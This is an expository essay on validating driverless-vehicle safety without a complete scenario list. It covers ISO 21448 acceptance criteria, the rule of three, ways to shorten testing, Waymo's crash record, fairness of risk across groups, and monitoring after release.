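The engineers could leave the loop unfenced and argue that whatever their list misses will do very little harm. ISO 21448 allows this because it requires the absence of unreasonable risk, not a list of everything that can happen. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the standard's definition of unreasonable risk, taken from ISO 26262, as risk that is unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts".

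A formula shows what the engineers would have to prove. Let pᵢ be the share of encounters that belong to listed scenario i, and hᵢ the probability of harm in such an encounter. Let u be the share of encounters that the list leaves out, and h their average probability of harm. The total risk per encounter is then

R = (p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₘhₘ) + uh.

The man with the mirror contributes to the unlisted risk, the product uh, because his risk differs greatly from that of the people the engineers tested in his cell. The engineers can estimate the listed risk from their tests and traffic counts. If the list were complete, the unlisted risk would be zero. Under the residual-risk reply, R only has to stay below some limit A, so u can be large as long as h is small.

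### How engineers set the limit

ISO 21448 calls the limit an acceptance criterion. Betschinske and colleagues describe several ways to justify one under the standard. For example, developers can show that nobody could reasonably reduce the risk further, that the system prevents more harm than it causes, or that it is at least as safe as comparable systems already in use, but they need a benchmark for each of these arguments.

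The standard's worked example is an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason, which may cause a rear-end collision. The criterion is that the system must not brake needlessly more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. Engineers divide the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. With invented figures of 600 billion km and 300,000 collisions, human drivers have one collision per 2 million km, so the system may brake needlessly at most once per 2 million km. The criterion is strict because most needless braking doesn't cause a collision, but it is also lenient because the benchmark includes collisions the system couldn't have prevented.

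For the shuttle, suppose the town accepts one injury per million encounters. At 1,000 encounters a day, that is about one injury every 2.7 years.

The town cannot calculate whether this is the right number. Poddey and colleagues write that the risk society tolerates keeps changing and depends partly on the cause. People may forgive a random hardware fault more readily than an error that every shuttle repeats.

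### The rule of three

The engineers now have to show that the shuttle meets the limit. Suppose it has n encounters and injures nobody. If the encounters are independent draws from the same traffic, with an average probability p of injury, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

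p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Under the rule, a driverless fleet would need to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock's 2016 estimate of 12.5 years for 100 cars is based on this distance.

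The shuttle would need 3 million encounters without an injury. That would take one shuttle just over eight years, or ten shuttles about ten months.

A shuttle that is safer than required can easily fail this test. With half the permitted risk, it has only a 22% chance of finishing without an injury, and with a tenth of the permitted risk, a 74% chance. After an injury, the engineers can't simply keep driving until the average looks acceptable because, as Betschinske and colleagues explain, extending a failed test gives a system that is too dangerous another chance to pass by luck. If the harm is serious, the engineers have to modify the system and restart the test from zero.

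The required distance also depends on how confident the engineers want to be. It is −ln(α)/A, where α is the accepted chance of passing a system that is worse than the limit. The distance is therefore 1.1/A for 67% confidence, 3/A for 95% and 4.6/A for 99%. ISO 21448 doesn't prescribe a confidence level, but its example uses 67%.

### Sampling the street instead of the list

Engineers draw simulated encounters from their list, so three million harmless runs can limit only the listed risk. On the loop, the encounters depend on what people in the town actually bring there. Mirrors, horses and wheelie bins appear in their actual proportions, whether or not they are on the list, and an injury counts whatever caused it. If 3 million encounters on the loop produce no injury, R is below one in a million with 95% confidence. The unlisted risk is part of R, so the same limit applies to it.

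The engineers can thus put an upper limit on the unlisted risk without being able to describe any of it. The limit is the same whether the danger comes from 100 kinds of surprise or, as in Koopman's other case, from 100,000, and it would be the same if the engineers had no list.

The drawback is that they don't learn what to fix. After 3 million encounters without incident, they still can't tell whether the shuttle handles mirrors well or just hasn't come across any.

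Poddey and colleagues rely on real-world observation to reveal what a model has left out, but they reject the idea that driving a large number of miles could by itself prove a vehicle safe. One of their reasons is that developers can't know whether a sample represents an open context until they have analysed what matters in that context. This is too strict for a shuttle on a fixed loop, whose engineers can get a representative sample by running the normal timetable, but it is a serious difficulty for a car maker choosing test routes for a million future customers.

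### What it costs to drive less

Replacing completeness with an acceptable residual risk would be much more practical if engineers could reach the same limit with less driving. Betschinske and colleagues used ISO 21448 to derive the required driving distance for an emergency braking system, then searched the literature for methods that might reduce it. They assessed ten methods, asking of each whether engineers can calculate the reduction in distance, what threatens the method's validity, what it still needs before it can be used, and how much the tester must know about the system's internals. They describe their ratings as subjective.

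They don't report an overall gain, because the saving depends on the system and the available data. But each method saves driving by assuming something:

| Method | How it saves driving | What the engineers assume |
|---|---|---|
| Count hazardous behaviour instead of harm | Needless braking is more frequent than collisions | They know how often the behaviour leads to harm |
| Test redundant channels separately | Each channel needs to meet only a modest target | The channels don't fail for the same reason |
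| Use experience with earlier vehicles | The test doesn't start from complete ignorance | The new system behaves like the old ones |
| Extrapolate from near misses | Near misses are more frequent than collisions | The chosen measure of a near miss predicts collisions |
| Choose difficult routes | Dangerous encounters happen more often | They can correct for how unusual the routes are |
| Replay old recordings | Nobody has to drive the distance again | The new sensors would have recorded much the same |
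| Run listed scenarios | Nobody has to wait for rare events | The list covers at least as much as the road would |

Some of the reductions in test distance are very large. If one needless braking in 50 causes a collision, the limit on needless braking can be 50 times the limit on collisions. With a limit of one collision per 2 million km, counting needless braking instead of collisions shortens the test from 6 million km to 120,000 km.

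Redundant sensors can reduce the testing needed even further. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shuttle's camera and lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss the same person once in a million, and the engineers can test each sensor with about 3,000 pedestrians instead of testing the pair with 3 million. But if one pedestrian in 10,000 carries a mirror that defeats both sensors, the shuttle misses people at least 100 times as often as the engineers calculated. The shorter tests will probably not reveal this, since 3,000 pedestrians are unlikely to include anyone with a mirror.

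Betschinske and colleagues consider extrapolation from near misses very promising. In studies by Åsljung and others of ordinary driving, it gave collision rates consistent with traffic statistics and needed much less driving than a test like the rule of three. However, the results depended strongly on how the researchers measured a near miss. For an automated vehicle, the measure would often rely on its sensors, so a shuttle that never detects the man with the mirror would record no near miss, however close it came to him.

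In each of these methods, engineers replace driving with assumptions about the system or the street. Plain driving limits the risk from unlisted scenarios because it requires so few of these assumptions. A test that replaces more driving with assumptions gives less protection against what the engineers don't know.

### The record of a large fleet

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles in commercial service without a human driver, almost the 275 million that seemed an impractical test distance in 2016. It drove them in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

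The company compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It takes the human figures from police reports, leaves out freeways, and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adds an estimate for injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The counts in this table follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences:

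| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The limits treat the human figures as exact and the crashes as independent, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

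Independent evidence also comes from an earlier, smaller sample studied by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the institute compared about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with roughly 222 billion human miles in the same places and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

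Waymo counts crashes regardless of cause or fault, so its count includes those caused by unlisted hazards. The upper limit on three serious crashes is 8.8, or one per 31 million miles. So on these streets and in these years, unlisted hazards together caused serious injury at no more than about 15% of the human rate from all causes. This is strong evidence against the view that an open context must make a driverless car more dangerous than a human driver.

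Waymo's figures are weaker evidence about deaths, which they combine with serious injuries. The 95% upper bound is 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles if none of the three crashes was fatal, and 2.9 if all three were. Neither is below the 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used for human drivers, so even this many miles can't show that the cars kill fewer people.

The driving record is weakest as evidence about rare disasters. If an unlisted event happened on average once in a billion miles and killed 20 people each time, it would add two deaths per 100 million miles, almost twice the human rate from all causes. Yet the chance of driving 271 million miles without encountering it would be 76%.

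These counts also leave out hazards that haven't yet injured anyone, such as the flood in San Antonio. They include a car illegally passing a school bus only if somebody gets hurt.

### Miles from other places and older software

A limit on risk estimated from past driving applies to future driving only if the two are alike. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that Waymo's record comes entirely from urban roads the company had mapped in advance. The service is also expanding beyond the places that record covers. In October 2026, Waymo opened rides to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, added nearly 250 square miles of territory across five cities, and introduced a new version of one of its vehicles.

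The injury figures depend on how the cars are used as well as where. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of the company's miles in the state now carry no passenger. Since a human-driven car always has at least a driver who could be injured, these empty miles may make Waymo's injury figures look better, though probably not by much. Airbag deployments in any vehicle should depend far less on whether anyone is in the Waymo, and they fell by the same 82%.

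Software changes raise the same problem. The 271 million miles cover many releases, and a single release was enough to make cars unsafe around school buses after years of driving past them. In principle, the engineers should restart the count whenever they change anything that could affect safety. Waymo's total grew by about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, or about 17 million a month. The human benchmark for serious-injury crashes is 0.21 per million miles, so by the rule of three a new release would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it is no worse than the benchmark. The fleet drives that far in less than a month. Showing the same for deaths would take 275 million miles on unchanged software, or about 16 months of driving.

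Starting from zero in each new city or with each new release would be wasteful, so developers argue that the new conditions are like the old ones in every respect that matters. But this means claiming that their description of the conditions is sufficient, and a description can leave something out just as a list of scenarios can. Someone who moves the shuttle to another town because it has the same kinds of street, weather and traffic may not notice that the new town has a mirror factory. So the residual-risk reply avoids the problem of completeness only for the conditions that the engineers have sampled.

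### A thousand shuttles on the same afternoon

The rule of three also assumes that encounters are independent. Suppose a company runs 1,000 shuttles in similar towns, each with 1,000 encounters a day. If none of the 3 million encounters in the first three days causes an injury, the formula gives an upper bound of one injury per million encounters, the same bound as for a single shuttle over eight years.

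The evidence is much weaker, however. Three days in June include no ice, no last day of term and probably no power cut. For dangers that affect the whole fleet on particular days, the sample is only three days. The 95% upper bound on the share of days with such a danger is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. A large fleet finds rare objects such as mirrors quickly because they turn up independently in different towns, but it finds rare days little faster than one shuttle would.

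In San Francisco in 2023, a line of robotaxis stopped in the street. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* cites an explanation that a nearby concert had overloaded the phone network. Stopped cars can do harm without crashing, for example by delaying a fire engine. The city's fire department reported 74 cases in which robotaxis interfered with its work. No one showed that any of these cases had injured a person, so a test that counts only injuries would treat all 74 as harmless.

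### Who bears the risk

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen, also objects to judging safety by an average. It gives the example of a hypothetical technology that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Many people would still consider it unacceptable despite the much lower overall risk, because it makes travel safer for people in cars at the expense of people on foot.

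The shuttle's mirror problem shows that a low average risk can include a high risk to one person. In the invented figures from earlier, someone carries a mirror across the street once in ten million encounters, and the shuttle then harms that person one time in 20. This adds one injury per 200 million encounters, which is negligible beside a limit of one per million. But a glazier who carries a mirror in front of the shuttle faces a 1 in 20 chance of injury each time, a risk the town would never knowingly ask anyone to accept.

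Koopman and Widen propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, usually including a limit on total risk. Other constraints might limit the risk to particular groups or forbid certain behaviour. One of their examples is a driving system that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. They think people would find it unreasonable to automate a breach of traffic law even if a study showed that it reduced rear-end collisions. American regulators already act somewhat in this way. When they recall a vehicle, they look for specific defects and patterns of incidents, and haven't historically weighed its net effect on safety. Waymo, for example, had to fix how its vehicles behaved around school buses, regardless of their average safety.

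This is the most persuasive objection to relying on a single limit, but it doesn't show that existing fleets have an unacceptable pattern of crashes. Waymo's cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers. That reduction is larger than the one for injury crashes as a whole, which is the opposite of the pattern Koopman and Widen imagine. The insurance institute's study found that the cars crashed more often than human drivers in only one city, Austin. In Waymo's later figures, injury crashes in Austin are 84% below the benchmark. The results may differ because they cover different periods or count different kinds of crashes.

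Koopman and Widen also point out that 11 of the 74 fire department incidents took place in the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The number is hard to interpret because, as they say, the district is among the busiest in the country for emergency calls.

Limiting the risk to each group requires more testing. If the town caps pedestrian injuries at a fifth of the total it will accept, the engineers need 15 million clean encounters instead of 3 million. They also need to know which groups to check. They can compare pedestrians with cyclists, or one district with another, because they record that information, but they can't notice that the shuttle endangers people carrying mirrors until someone records what people carry. An average includes unlisted hazards, but checking whether it is fair requires a list of the groups it might be unfair to.

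### Watching for changes after release

No amount of driving before release can show what will happen after the town changes. ISO 21448 therefore requires developers to keep monitoring the vehicle in use and to check whether their estimate of the residual risk was accurate. Koopman and Widen doubt that developers can always reach an acceptable risk before release, and prefer the approach of UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles. It allows for considerable uncertainty at release, and requires developers to track safety performance indicators and act on what they find.

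Injuries are a poor indicator because they are rare. Suppose the shuttle injures someone once in a million encounters and has a near miss once in 10,000. Then a change in the town makes both ten times as common. The interval between injuries falls from about 1,000 days to 100, so the engineers might wait months for the first one. Near misses rise from one every ten days to one a day. After a week with seven near misses, the engineers can be almost certain that something has changed.

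Poddey and colleagues propose assumption monitors, which would make this kind of monitoring systematic because developers derive them from the assumptions behind each step of the design. For example, the shuttle's engineers assume that its camera can see a pedestrian's body. They could monitor this assumption by recording the shuttle's distance from each person when it first detects them. If the man lowers his mirror halfway across and the shuttle first detects him 6 metres ahead, it logs a late detection, even though nobody had thought of mirrors. The engineers can then find the cause in the video before anyone gets hurt.

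Poddey and colleagues add constraint monitors, which check whether the vehicle is, for any reason, nearing a state that the developers have forbidden. For the shuttle, such a state might be moving faster than walking pace within a metre of a person. They call the combination of valid assumptions and enforced constraints a double barrier. The vehicle would be safe if all the assumptions held, and the constraints should still prevent an unacceptable loss if one failed.

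Both kinds of monitor miss anything the shuttle doesn't detect. If the man keeps the mirror up and jumps out of the way, the shuttle records an empty street. A security camera or a complaint from a passenger might reveal what happened, so the engineers should collect evidence that doesn't come from the shuttle's sensors.

Monitoring is a good answer to change because the engineers only have to notice a problem soon after it starts, instead of predicting what people will build or carry in ten years. But the residents bear the risk in the meantime, and the first sign of a problem may be an injury. Exposing them to that risk is easier to justify if the company begins with one slow shuttle and adds more as the evidence accumulates.

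### A limit on harm is not a complete list

For the shuttle's list to be complete in probability, u would have to be below some small δ. Harmless driving can't show this because it only puts a limit on uh, which can be small even when u is large. Suppose that 1% of the shuttle's encounters are unlisted (u = 0.01) and that one in 100,000 of those causes harm (h = 0.00001). The unlisted risk is then one in ten million, a tenth of what the town accepts, even though the list misses ten encounters a day.

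The implication holds in the other direction. The average probability of harm h can't exceed 1, so if u is below one in ten million, the product uh is too. Completeness in probability is therefore the stronger property, and engineers who achieve it for a small enough δ also get a low unlisted risk. To test for completeness directly, they would have to count how often new kinds of encounter turn up, as in a Good–Turing estimate, and not only how often somebody gets hurt.

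The residual-risk reply thus gives up completeness. This is reasonable, since the town cares about injuries, not about whether the engineers' vocabulary covers everything on the street. A driving record can justify opening a service to the public, or keeping it open, without anyone claiming to have foreseen every situation. But the engineers can't use that record to find out what next month's software will do. For that they need scenarios they can run in simulation overnight, before the new version drives on the street.
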